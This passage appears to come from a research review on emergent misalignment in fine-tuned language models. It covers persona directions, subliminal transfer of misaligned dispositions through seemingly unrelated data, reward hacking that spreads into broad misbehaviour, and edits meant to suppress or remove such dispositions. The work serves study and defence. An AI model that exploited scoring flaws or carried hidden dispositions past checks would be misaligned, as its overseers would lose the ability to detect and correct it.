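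The other explanation is that the change is a by-product of shared weights. In the linear approximation used for task arithmetic, a delta τ changes the output on an unrelated question x by τ · ∇f(x; W). The training loss covers only the training examples, so it doesn't keep this product at zero for other inputs. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, connect this to catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a model learned before. Minegishi and colleagues also propose a version of this explanation, in which some features of the training data lie close to harmful features inside the model, so strengthening one also strengthens the other.

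Zhang and colleagues found some support for the by-product explanation. They measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and the two sets of shifts were fairly similar. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike for prompts whose activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning. This pattern would be less expected if the model had switched character everywhere.

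Both explanations could be partly right. A model might already have a direction for a malicious character, and training might use it because it overlaps with what the narrow task requires.

### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that broad misalignment is a solution with lower training loss than narrow misalignment. Zhang and colleagues add that this argument rests on measures of how efficient and stable each solution is. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about everything, or to recognise medical questions and give bad advice only there. Both rules fit the training data, which contain only medical questions. But the narrow rule needs an extra step to detect the subject, and training on these data doesn't reward the model for learning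 that step.

Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs in which the model learned the narrow rule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which the model with the lower training loss also behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found shrank as they added test questions, so most were probably noise. In most of their other combinations of models and datasets, misalignment increased as training loss fell. However, they used LoRA throughout and varied only the learning-rate schedule in this search, so a different method might find a narrower solution.

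### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the fine-tuning method affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, once with LoRA at rank 32 and once by updating every weight. The data, starting weights and prompt format were identical, but full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.06%. Only the LoRA models differed reliably from matching models trained on secure code.

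In LoRA fine-tuning, raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced misaligned answers from 10.4% to 1.3%, while the share of answers containing insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. The rank-1 run, which had the least capacity to learn the narrow behaviour, therefore changed the model's disposition most. Higher-rank models often answered in code, which left less prose to judge, but misalignment also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

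Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so training uses an existing misaligned persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the mechanism. To test this, they estimated a persona direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. LoRA training on insecure code moved the model in this direction (cosine 0.17 at rank 1 and 0.05 at rank 64), while full fine-tuning moved it the opposite way (cosine −0.10).

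They also measured how far each instruction-tuned model had drifted back towards the base model, which the erosion explanation predicts. All four versions, trained on secure or insecure code by either method, drifted back about equally, but only the LoRA model trained on insecure code became misaligned. This is good evidence that forgetting alone does not cause the misbehaviour. The evidence for the persona is less independent, because they estimated its direction from the misaligned LoRA models themselves.

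The persona also seems to be a less specific shortcut than their explanation suggests. Before training, pushing the instruction-tuned model's activations towards the persona reduced the loss at a rate of 0.52 on insecure code, but also at a rate of 0.37 on secure code. A random direction had almost no effect.

Full fine-tuning didn't prevent misalignment when the training examples were openly harmful. The table shows the results for four datasets, including how strongly the persona direction still affected the training loss after fine-tuning (last column).

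| Training data | Harm rating of examples | Misaligned answers | Effect of persona on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Misalignment followed the order of the last column, though it did not simply increase with the harmfulness of the examples. However, four items would match in order by chance one time in 24, and each result comes from a single training run per model. Drake and Eberstadt propose that, inside the model, bad advice is already close to broad misalignment and insecure code is further away, so training on bad advice produces broad misalignment whatever the method. Their direct measure of this distance separated the datasets only weakly.

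The contrast between methods may be particular to this model. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, LoRA training on insecure code produced little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' experiments. After training, Google's Gemma-2-27B wrote insecure code about twice as often (21% against 10%), but its misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. A model can evidently learn to write insecure code with little change in disposition, but operators can't yet predict which models will.

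### A persona direction moved between models

To check whether the persona direction causes misbehaviour, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining and had never trained on the harmful data. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. A direction for sentiment produced 0.4%, no more than the unmodified model. The 2.8% figure is an average over three training runs. They left out a fourth because it produced only one misaligned answer, too few to estimate a direction.

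This transplant moves a disposition without the skill, which is almost the reverse of a graft. It suggests that related models represent some dispositions in similar ways, but the effect is small and depends on the recipient. Drake and Eberstadt's findings about which recipients can express the persona are also hard to reconcile. They chose this design because the base model became incoherent under steering, yet in a later test the base model gave misaligned answers and two instruction-tuned models resisted.

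There also seems to be more than one misaligned persona. After correction for directions in which all activations tend to vary, the persona directions for code and medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs among the four datasets had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code were much more similar, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. An operator who monitored only the direction from insecure code could miss most of a change that came from bad financial advice.

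### How far the change spreads

Once a model has learned a harmful habit in one domain, its behaviour in others is fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers and measured how often the habit appeared inside and outside the training domain. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(outside rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(inside rate)

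Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in its training domain would give them 16% of the time elsewhere. If it gave them 84% of the time in its training domain, it would give them about 34% of the time elsewhere.

Different models and training settings fell near the same line for each pair of domains. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training time mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar slopes for unsafe advice, which fits Drake and Eberstadt's proposal that the method matters less when the examples are openly harmful. Updating only the last three layers gave a flatter line than updating only the first three, so the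 spread of unsafe advice depends partly on which weights change. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers were updated. The fitted lines predicted held-out models much better for flattery than for unsafe advice.

How far misalignment spreads also depends on the kind of request. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They trained a model on harmful answers for one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task, so a model that learned to tutor harmfully in medicine was likely to tutor harmfully in finance. In experiments with artificial tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks that a small model had already learned well. They suggest that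 the model performs a well-learned task with computations shared across many subjects, which again points to shared weights.

### Doubts about the measurements

Several groups in 2026 questioned how robust these results are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after about 40 safe examples and seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. They also found that sudden changes in the LoRA weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not reliably accompany changes in behaviour.

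Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial misalignment, so their evidence is stronger against claims about recovery than against the existence of the misalignment. The evidence comes from one model, but it shows that a feature as superficial as answer length can look like a lasting change in disposition.

Domingues and colleagues are more concerned with how misalignment is measured. They cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who rescored the same answers with different judges and thresholds and got substantially different rates of misalignment. The rate also depends on the denominator. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original experiment on the Qwen coding model, 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% of all its answers.

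The same test can lead an operator to mistake a damaged skill for a misaligned disposition. A model that recommends a dangerous dose may have become indifferent to the user's health or may have forgotten the right dose, and a judge who sees only the answer can't tell which.

To address these problems, Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark with 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It excludes items on the subject the model was trained on and measures capability separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, 12 of which had a matching harmless version with the same prompts. The harmless versions caused almost no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test prompts can explain the effect. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. Despite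 the criticisms, there is therefore good evidence that emergent misalignment exists, but little reason to compare a single percentage across studies.

### Skill training closer to practice

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring rule, is a more realistic source of the problem than deliberately insecure code or bad medical advice, which are unlikely to make up most of a developer's training data. Reward hacking can arise while a model is learning a useful skill. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as one demonstration that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment. According to Askin and colleagues, filtering out episodes with reward hacking did not remove the later misalignment. Taylor and colleagues also found broader misbehaviour after models learned to exploit scoring on harmless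 tasks.

This makes METR's third case, the model that cheats on its tests, more worrying for a graft. The cheating may be one sign of a wider change, and deleting the transcripts that contain it may leave the rest of that change in place.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. A malicious persona is unlikely to explain the effect of the upvoted answers. Forgetting seems more plausible, since neither set gave the models practice in the behavior they had learned from earlier safety training.

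### Training a disposition directly

If skill and disposition share weights, training a disposition should sometimes damage a skill. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to teach small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to feedback. The training data was 1,085 examples that several larger models had written and revised in stages. At first, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights seemed to improve, as its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 14.6% to 29.9%.

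The improvement came from limiting answers to 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%. The apparent gain in awareness of uncertainty also disappeared when the judge received the same instructions for both models. The trained model had learned to write self-correcting phrases such as "let me reconsider", but in another test it recovered from its mistakes after a correction less often than the original did (7.5% of the time, against 10.5%).

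Fine-tuning lowered the coding score of a model with 1.7 billion weights from 83.5% to 67.7%, or to 62.8% when LoRA covered more of the matrices. But 89% of the training answers were essays rather than code, and the model began to answer coding questions with essays. Much of the drop may therefore come from learning to answer in the wrong form rather than from losing coding skill. A similar experiment on French cooking avoided this problem, yet a Gemma model's answers included only 38% of the required facts after training, down from 45%, even though the training answers contained the right facts. Trying to change a model's disposition can thus easily reduce its performance, but these models were very small, and better training data might do less harm.

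### Subliminal learning

A disposition can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers developed the same preference. Askin and colleagues report that misalignment passed in the same way through numbers, code and worked solutions.

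Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights, and the linear approximation gives a simple version of it. Let the teacher's weights be W + τ and the student's be W. On any input x, their outputs differ by about τ · ∇f(x; W). If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

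student's change = η · (τ · ∇f(x; W)) · ∇f(x; W)

The dot product of this change with τ is η · (τ · ∇f(x; W))², which can't be negative because η is positive and the other factor is a square. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student's weights partly in the teacher's direction or, if the product is zero, neither towards nor away from it. If the student starts from different weights, its gradients are different, so the product no longer contains a square and can be negative.

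This argument applies only to the teacher's delta as a whole. Let τ be (1, 1), with the skill in the first weight and the disposition in the second. An input with gradient (1, 1) moves both weights towards the teacher's. One with gradient (1, 0) moves only the skill weight. One with gradient (2, −1) moves the disposition weight away from the teacher's, although the update's dot product with τ is still positive. The theory therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that a disposition will transfer through unrelated data.

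### How general the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on low-rank training. They prompted a Qwen model to love a particular animal, collected 10,000 number sequences from it and trained student models on them at different LoRA ranks. The preference transferred weakly at very low and very high ranks, most strongly in between, and not at all with full fine-tuning. The rank at which transfer was strongest varied by animal, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles.

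The prompt mattered just as much. After training at LoRA rank 32 on data from a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about preferences, up from 8.9% before training, when given the same standard system prompt as in training, which tells the model that it is Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A simplified theory of one small training step can't predict whether the effect will survive thousands of steps or a change of prompt.

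In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that the student often picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, data from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 508 of 900 comparisons, a trait from the same group, such as the same family of colours, gained more than the teacher's own. Related traits also spread through solutions to GSM8K's mathematics problems and through Python code. A test for only the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss what had passed to the student. These students all used LoRA at rank 8, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply to them.

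### Skill deltas from a drifted model's outputs

Instead of copying a drifted model's weights, an operator might have it solve problems and train the trusted copy on the good solutions. This can transfer the drifted model's disposition too, even if the resulting delta seems to contain only the skill. The drifted model descends from the trusted copy, and a shared origin makes subliminal learning likely, meaning that one model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

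Askin and colleagues tested something close to this. They misaligned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used it as a teacher to train a fresh copy, the student, in three ways. The student was trained to imitate the teacher's text, to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or to write its own text, which the teacher scored. Filters removed visibly misaligned answers from the teacher's text on general prompts. The table shows how often the student gave misaligned answers, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teacher.

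| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Mathematics prompts passed on much less misalignment than general prompts did, despite providing about six times as many examples, but the student's misalignment rate was still well above the original model's. The last row shows that a student can acquire the teacher's disposition without reading any text the teacher wrote. In a further test with Qwen3-14B, filtering the student's own misaligned answers out of this process did not change the outcome.

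The student's misalignment depended more on the teacher, the model that supplied the probabilities, than on the model that wrote the text. When the teacher was a model misaligned on medical tutoring, the student's average misalignment was about 52%, whether that model or one misaligned on sports summaries had written the answers. With the sports model as teacher, it was between 13% and 16%. An operator would therefore gain little by having a trustworthy model write the solutions if the drifted model still supplied the probabilities.

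Askin and colleagues used LoRA for these models too, so their results do not test Nief and colleagues' claim that full fine-tuning stops the transmission. Askin and colleagues also trained the disposition into their teachers instead of prompting for it, which is closer to a drifted model but makes the two sets of experiments hard to compare. Repeating the mathematics experiment with full fine-tuning would show whether the operator could rely on it. Solutions from people or unrelated models would avoid the shared origin but would not contain whatever the drifted model had learned on its own.

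## Can the disposition be removed without losing the skill?

If learning a skill also changes a model's disposition, an operator can try to remove the new disposition by editing the finished weights, or can repeat the training in a way that keeps it from forming. Researchers have tried both, mostly on models with emergent misalignment, and have had more success with changing the training.

### Splitting a delta before subtracting it

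Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxic text by subtracting a whole delta, which also subtracts anything useful in it. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model trained to give false answers still learns to write fluent, orderly text. Their method, Ext-Sub (extraction before subtraction), aims to subtract the falsehood and keep the fluency. It uses two LoRA deltas for LLaMA-7B. The "expert" delta comes from training on ordinary instructions and answers, and the "anti-expert" delta comes from training on the same instructions with untruthful answers that ChatGPT wrote.

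Ext-Sub treats each row of a weight change as a separate vector. For an expert row v⁺ and the matching anti-expert row v⁻, the steps are:

- shared direction: s = v⁺/‖v⁺‖ + v⁻/‖v⁻‖
- shared part of the anti-expert row: g = (v⁻ · s / ‖s‖²) · s
- deficient part: d = v⁻ − g
- edited row: v⁺ − λd

For example, let v⁺ be (5, 0) and v⁻ be (3, 4). The shared direction is (1.6, 0.8), the shared part is (4, 2) and the deficient part is (−1, 2). With λ = 1, the edited row is (6, −2). Subtracting the whole anti-expert row would give (2, −4), which removes most of the expert's learned change in the first entry.

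When the two rows have the same length, as here, the deficient part is half of v⁻ − v⁺. Ext-Sub then moves the expert further along the line from the anti-expert to the expert, much as a reasoning vector does with two donors. It also strengthens some of what the expert already learned (the first entry rises from 5 to 6), so part of any improvement could come from strengthening the expert rather than removing a deficiency.

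The table shows the share of answers that ChatGPT judged truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The anti-experts scored about 8%.

| Instruction data | Expert | Whole anti-expert subtracted | Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | Ext-Sub, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% | 34.6% |
| WizardLM | 25.0% | 24.8% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

The gains are small, and for WizardLM they are close to zero. Ext-Sub's clearer advantage is that it damages the model less. Plain subtraction, which subtracts the whole anti-expert, worked best at λ = 0.2, and at higher values the Alpaca model began to repeat itself. Ext-Sub could go up to λ = 2 without this problem. Hu, Li and colleagues also report that Ext-Sub did better than plain subtraction on toxicity but slightly worse on a test of factual consistency in summaries.

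An operator with a drifted model would have trouble finding the right pair of deltas for Ext-Sub, which treats whatever the two deltas share as general ability and the rest of the anti-expert as deficiency. If she used the drifted model as the anti-expert, its new skill would also count as deficiency, because the expert would lack it. As with reasoning vectors, she would need a second model with the disposition but not the skill, and to train one she would have to know what the disposition was.

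Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, make a similar split using whole matrices instead of separate rows. For each delta, they find the directions in which it changes a layer's output, then look for directions that all the deltas share. They treat directions as shared if an eigenvalue equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them meets a threshold of 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. Subtracting only the unshared part of a toxic delta reduced toxicity on ToxiGen by 47%, and they report that general knowledge scores held up. But the shared part depends on which deltas are compared, so an unwanted disposition common to all of them would count as shared knowledge and stay in the model.

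Removing a disposition may also require a different method from removing knowledge. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), a training objective designed to make models forget hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. A second objective, which pushed the model's activations on toxic inputs away from a direction associated with toxicity, reduced it by 6% to 24%. The toxicity directions in different layers were often dissimilar, so an edit designed for one layer might do little in another.

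### A persona subspace in the untouched model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to remove a disposition from a language model's weights. It is a single preprint covering one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and one fine-tuning method, LoRA, so its findings may not hold for other models or fine-tuning methods.

Nadaf first looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that track whether the writer is reckless or careful. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt, then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as giving reckless and harmful guidance and once after a prompt that described careful and helpful guidance. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations had to come from the description of the writer. Nadaf did this for 12 questions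 in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) at 24 layers. For each subject, Nadaf used the four directions that best summarised the differences as a persona subspace.

The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and two random ones would score 0.0008. Most of the persona subspace is something other than writing style, since the shared persona directions overlapped the shared style directions by only 0.18. Style was a possible explanation because subspaces for style contrasts, such as formal versus casual writing, overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80.

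Nadaf tested whether the subspace affects behaviour by adding its main direction to the activations of the untouched model at layers 18, 24 and 30. 5.6% of answers were misaligned when the added vector was a fifth of the typical activation length, and 45.4% were at three tenths. Random directions of the same size produced no misaligned answers. Stronger steering soon made the text incoherent.

Training three published models separately on bad medical, financial and sporting advice also shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. Their similarity score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. Drake and Eberstadt found that persona directions from different datasets had little in common, which seems to contradict this result, but the two measures are quite different. For financial and sporting advice, the cosine between Drake and Eberstadt's directions was 0.57 before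 they corrected for directions in which all activations tend to vary, and 0.04 afterwards.

### Three edits to the finished weights

An operator might hope to delete this subspace from the weights and keep everything else. Nadaf tried three versions of the idea and scored them by log-probabilities, without generating any answers. For each test question, the misalignment margin is

margin = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

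where both answers are fixed in advance. A successful edit should lower this margin and leave other measures alone.

The first edit tested whether a bad disposition can be separated from the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf extracted one set of directions for being a misaligned assistant and another for quoting a villain as a helpful assistant. Nadaf then removed from the first set whatever it shared with the second, and deleted what remained from weights in the untouched model. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23, while a similar margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the edit was selective.

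In the second edit, Nadaf subtracted from the weight deltas of the three misaligned models the part that wrote along the persona subspace. Of the three edits, this came closest to separating a disposition delta from a skill delta. It did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the models. Where the edit had a clear effect, it weakened the narrow behaviour more than the broad misalignment. The subtracted part was 0.3% of the weight change, about the share expected by chance, because the subspace had at most 12 of the 5,120 dimensions.

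The third edit stopped six matrices in the untouched model from writing to the subspace. Nadaf used it to test whether such an edit removes a disposition or only suppresses it.

### Where a trait shows up and where training writes it

The persona subspace strongly affects behaviour, but the weight change hardly touches it directly. For example, suppose one layer writes a number x into the residual stream, and the next layer multiplies x by 3 and writes the result along the direction that tracks a trait. If training raises x from 0 to 1 and leaves the second layer unchanged, the value along the trait direction rises from 0 to 3. The weight change has no component along that direction, so trying to remove one would leave the value at 3.

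Another of Nadaf's experiments fits this explanation. Nadaf trained a model on bad advice while blocking all weight updates along the persona subspace in the matrices that write to the residual stream. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the block. When Nadaf allowed updates only along the subspace, misalignment reached 11.5% and the narrow behaviour was much weaker than usual. Training can therefore produce misalignment through these weight directions when the others are blocked, but it normally uses others.

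There may be many of those other directions. Drake and Eberstadt took a model that had become misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only the largest components of its weight change. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components, and approached its full rate only when they had kept many. Removing one or two components would probably not have eliminated the misalignment.

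Nadaf also built a second set of eight directions from the weight changes of the three misaligned models. Those changes were about a hundred times as concentrated in these directions as expected by chance. Preventing a new training run from changing the weights along them lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. But it also lowered the margin for portraying a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking the random directions left that margin about the same. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

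Nadaf has not tried deleting this second set from a finished model, so the failures cover only one way of turning an activation direction into a weight edit. A more promising way would be to compute how much each weight affects the activation along the persona direction. In the small example, this gradient would point to both the second layer and the first, where the change happened. Nadaf did not compute this gradient, which needs only one backward pass per test question.

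### Suppression and removal

An edited model may behave well because the disposition is gone or because it is only suppressed. Nadaf's reconstitution test tries to tell these apart by measuring how hard it is to bring the misaligned behaviour back. The researcher adds the persona direction to the activations in increasing doses and records the smallest dose that raises the misalignment margin by 4, which multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer over the aligned one by about 55. If the disposition has been removed, this dose should be higher than for the unedited model, and the margin should rise more slowly as the dose increases.

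Neither happened. Both models received a dose of 0.15 times the typical activation length, and the margin rose about 21% faster in the edited model. Random directions had little effect, so the edited model was not simply sensitive to any disturbance. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the newly extracted subspace was inside the one the edit was meant to clear.

The first part of the test is weaker evidence than it looks. The edit stops six matrices from writing along the persona direction, but the test adds that direction directly to the activations, bypassing those matrices. The later layers are unchanged, so they would respond the same way even if the edit had completely stopped the model from producing the direction on its own. The repeated extraction is more informative because it shows the edited model still produces the direction when a prompt describes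 a reckless writer. That isn't very surprising, since a model with 48 layers has 96 matrices of this kind and the edit left 90 of them unchanged.

Nadaf also ran the test on the untouched model, which had no misalignment to remove. Even the highest dose left misaligned answers less likely than aligned ones on average. It would be more convincing to edit a misaligned model, confirm that its written answers had improved, and then measure the dose that brought the misalignment back.

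A prompt can sometimes have a similar effect to an injection. When a prompt invited the bad behaviour, the edited model's misalignment margin rose even though nothing was injected into its activations. Nadaf's main text says the rise was large enough to count as a return of the behaviour, but the appendix says it was not.

Later training can also bring a behaviour back while the edit remains in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further fine-tuning could largely restore the original behaviour, but it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. An operator who inspected the weights would therefore find the edit almost intact even if the behaviour had returned.

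Removing the persona from a misaligned model's activations while it runs has reduced misalignment more than Nadaf's weight edits did. In Nadaf's model, it eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10% by removing a model's own persona direction from a band of layers. Removing it from every layer reduced them to 3.1% but made answers less coherent. The remaining misalignment suggests that other mechanisms in the finished models also produced it, or that the method missed part of the persona.

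### Removing the subspace during training

The same operation worked far better when Nadaf applied it throughout training. The table compares several changes to the training process, each with its own control. The rows use different models, datasets and tests, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Change to training | Misaligned answers: control / changed | Narrow behaviour: control / changed |
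|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed from activations (Nadaf) | 27.7% / 0.0% | 90.2% / 0.0% |
| One persona direction removed from activations (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.4% / 1.6% | 10.4% / 8.0% |
| Inoculation prompting (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.75% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 9.7% |

At layers 18, 24 and 30, Nadaf replaced each activation vector h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the perpendicular directions of the persona subspace. This sets the vector's component in the subspace to zero and leaves the rest alone. It also stops training signals from passing back through those directions. Nadaf switched it off before testing, so the improvement came from what the weights had learned.

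With the persona subspace removed, none of the 2,100 test answers was misaligned, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The result held after a second pass through the training data, on a different dataset, and after correcting for the subspace's large overlap with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character. The experiment lacked a control that removed a random subspace the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. Removing such a subspace might do more damage than removing an arbitrary one.

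The intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour of giving reckless financial advice. The measurement cannot show that the skill was lost, because a judge scored every answer for alignment, and financial answers counted as the narrow behaviour if they scored below 50. Any method that makes the model's answers much better aligned will therefore seem to eliminate the narrow behaviour. For the same reason, it means little that a model trained on harmless data kept its task perfectly under the same intervention.

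The main limit on the evidence about removing dispositions is that, in most of these experiments, the narrow task is itself bad conduct, so losing it is not the same as losing a useful skill. An operator might be glad if the model stopped giving reckless financial advice, but she would want to know whether it had also failed to learn the facts about finance in the same training data, or had lost the ability to write a convincing villain. Nadaf did not test the model trained without the subspace for general ability or for how well it portrays bad characters.

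### Removing concepts with less damage

Insecure code is a slightly better test case than reckless advice, because writing even an unsafe program takes skill. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code while removing a single persona direction from its later layers. Misaligned answers fell to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% in a control run that removed a random direction, and the model wrote insecure code almost as often as the control did. This is the best evidence in their paper that training can leave out a disposition and keep a narrow habit.

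This result comes from one training run per condition. The habit was also much more common (27.8%) in the unmodified run used for inoculation, so removing any direction may weaken the habit, unless it was measured differently in the two experiments.

Drake and Eberstadt credit the general approach to Casademunt and colleagues (2025), whose method is called concept-ablation fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues found directions in the model's activations using either principal component analysis, which picks out the main ways that activations vary, or a sparse autoencoder. They interpreted the directions to identify the unwanted ones, removed those from the activations during training, and put them back for testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

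Nadaf notes that concept-ablation fine-tuning finds its directions by comparing a model before and after it has become misaligned. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to prevent misalignment in a first training run, but the operator of a drifted model already has both checkpoints. She could compare them, choose the directions that look like changes in disposition, and retrain the trusted copy with those directions ablated. She would need the data that taught the drifted model its skill, and someone would have to recognise the unwanted directions.

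Penalties have been less reliable than full removal. Nadaf cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a penalty on movement along a trait direction failed because the model learned to express the trait through other directions. In work by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data despite a penalty on the latents associated with it. Under Nadaf's full removal, misalignment was only 0.02% after a second pass, compared with 25.3% in the control. Training can still produce the bad behaviour under a penalty if the behaviour lowers the training loss by more than the penalty adds, whereas under full removal, movement along those particular directions can't lower the loss.

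### Steering towards a trait to prevent it

Preventative steering is a stranger method because it adds the unwanted trait during training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a trait's direction to a model's activations while training it on data that would normally teach the trait. Drake and Eberstadt explain that this cancels the pressure on the weights to acquire the trait.

Suppose that fitting the training examples requires an activation of 1 along the trait direction. If researchers add that 1 by steering during training, the weights don't have to produce it, and the trait is absent once the steering stops. If researchers subtract 1 instead, the weights have to produce 2 to fit the same examples, so once the steering stops the model has twice as much of the trait as it would after ordinary training.

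Something like this happened when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-weight model away from its persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers roughly doubled, from an average of 24.2% to 49.7%. The rate rose in all three training runs, while steering with random directions left it at 15.5% to 19.4%. Steering against a bad trait during training can therefore make the trait worse.

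Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona works when it is a shortcut for learning something else, as with insecure code, but can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Nadaf's results suggest that the type of intervention matters too, because removing the subspace prevented misalignment even with openly harmful financial advice. Training can compensate for subtracting a fixed amount by increasing the component, but it can't compensate for removal, which sets the component to zero whatever the weights do. The two experiments also used different model sizes and training methods, so finding out which difference mattered would require a direct comparison on one model.

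### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which groups led by Tan and by Wichers described in 2025, changes the training examples instead of the model's activations. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour or explains it, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The idea resembles the educational version of insecure code, where giving an innocent reason for the flaws prevented the broad misbehaviour.

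Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. In the instruction-tuned model, the share of answers that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, so the model could still write programs. The share of its code that was insecure fell from 27.8% to 9.7%.

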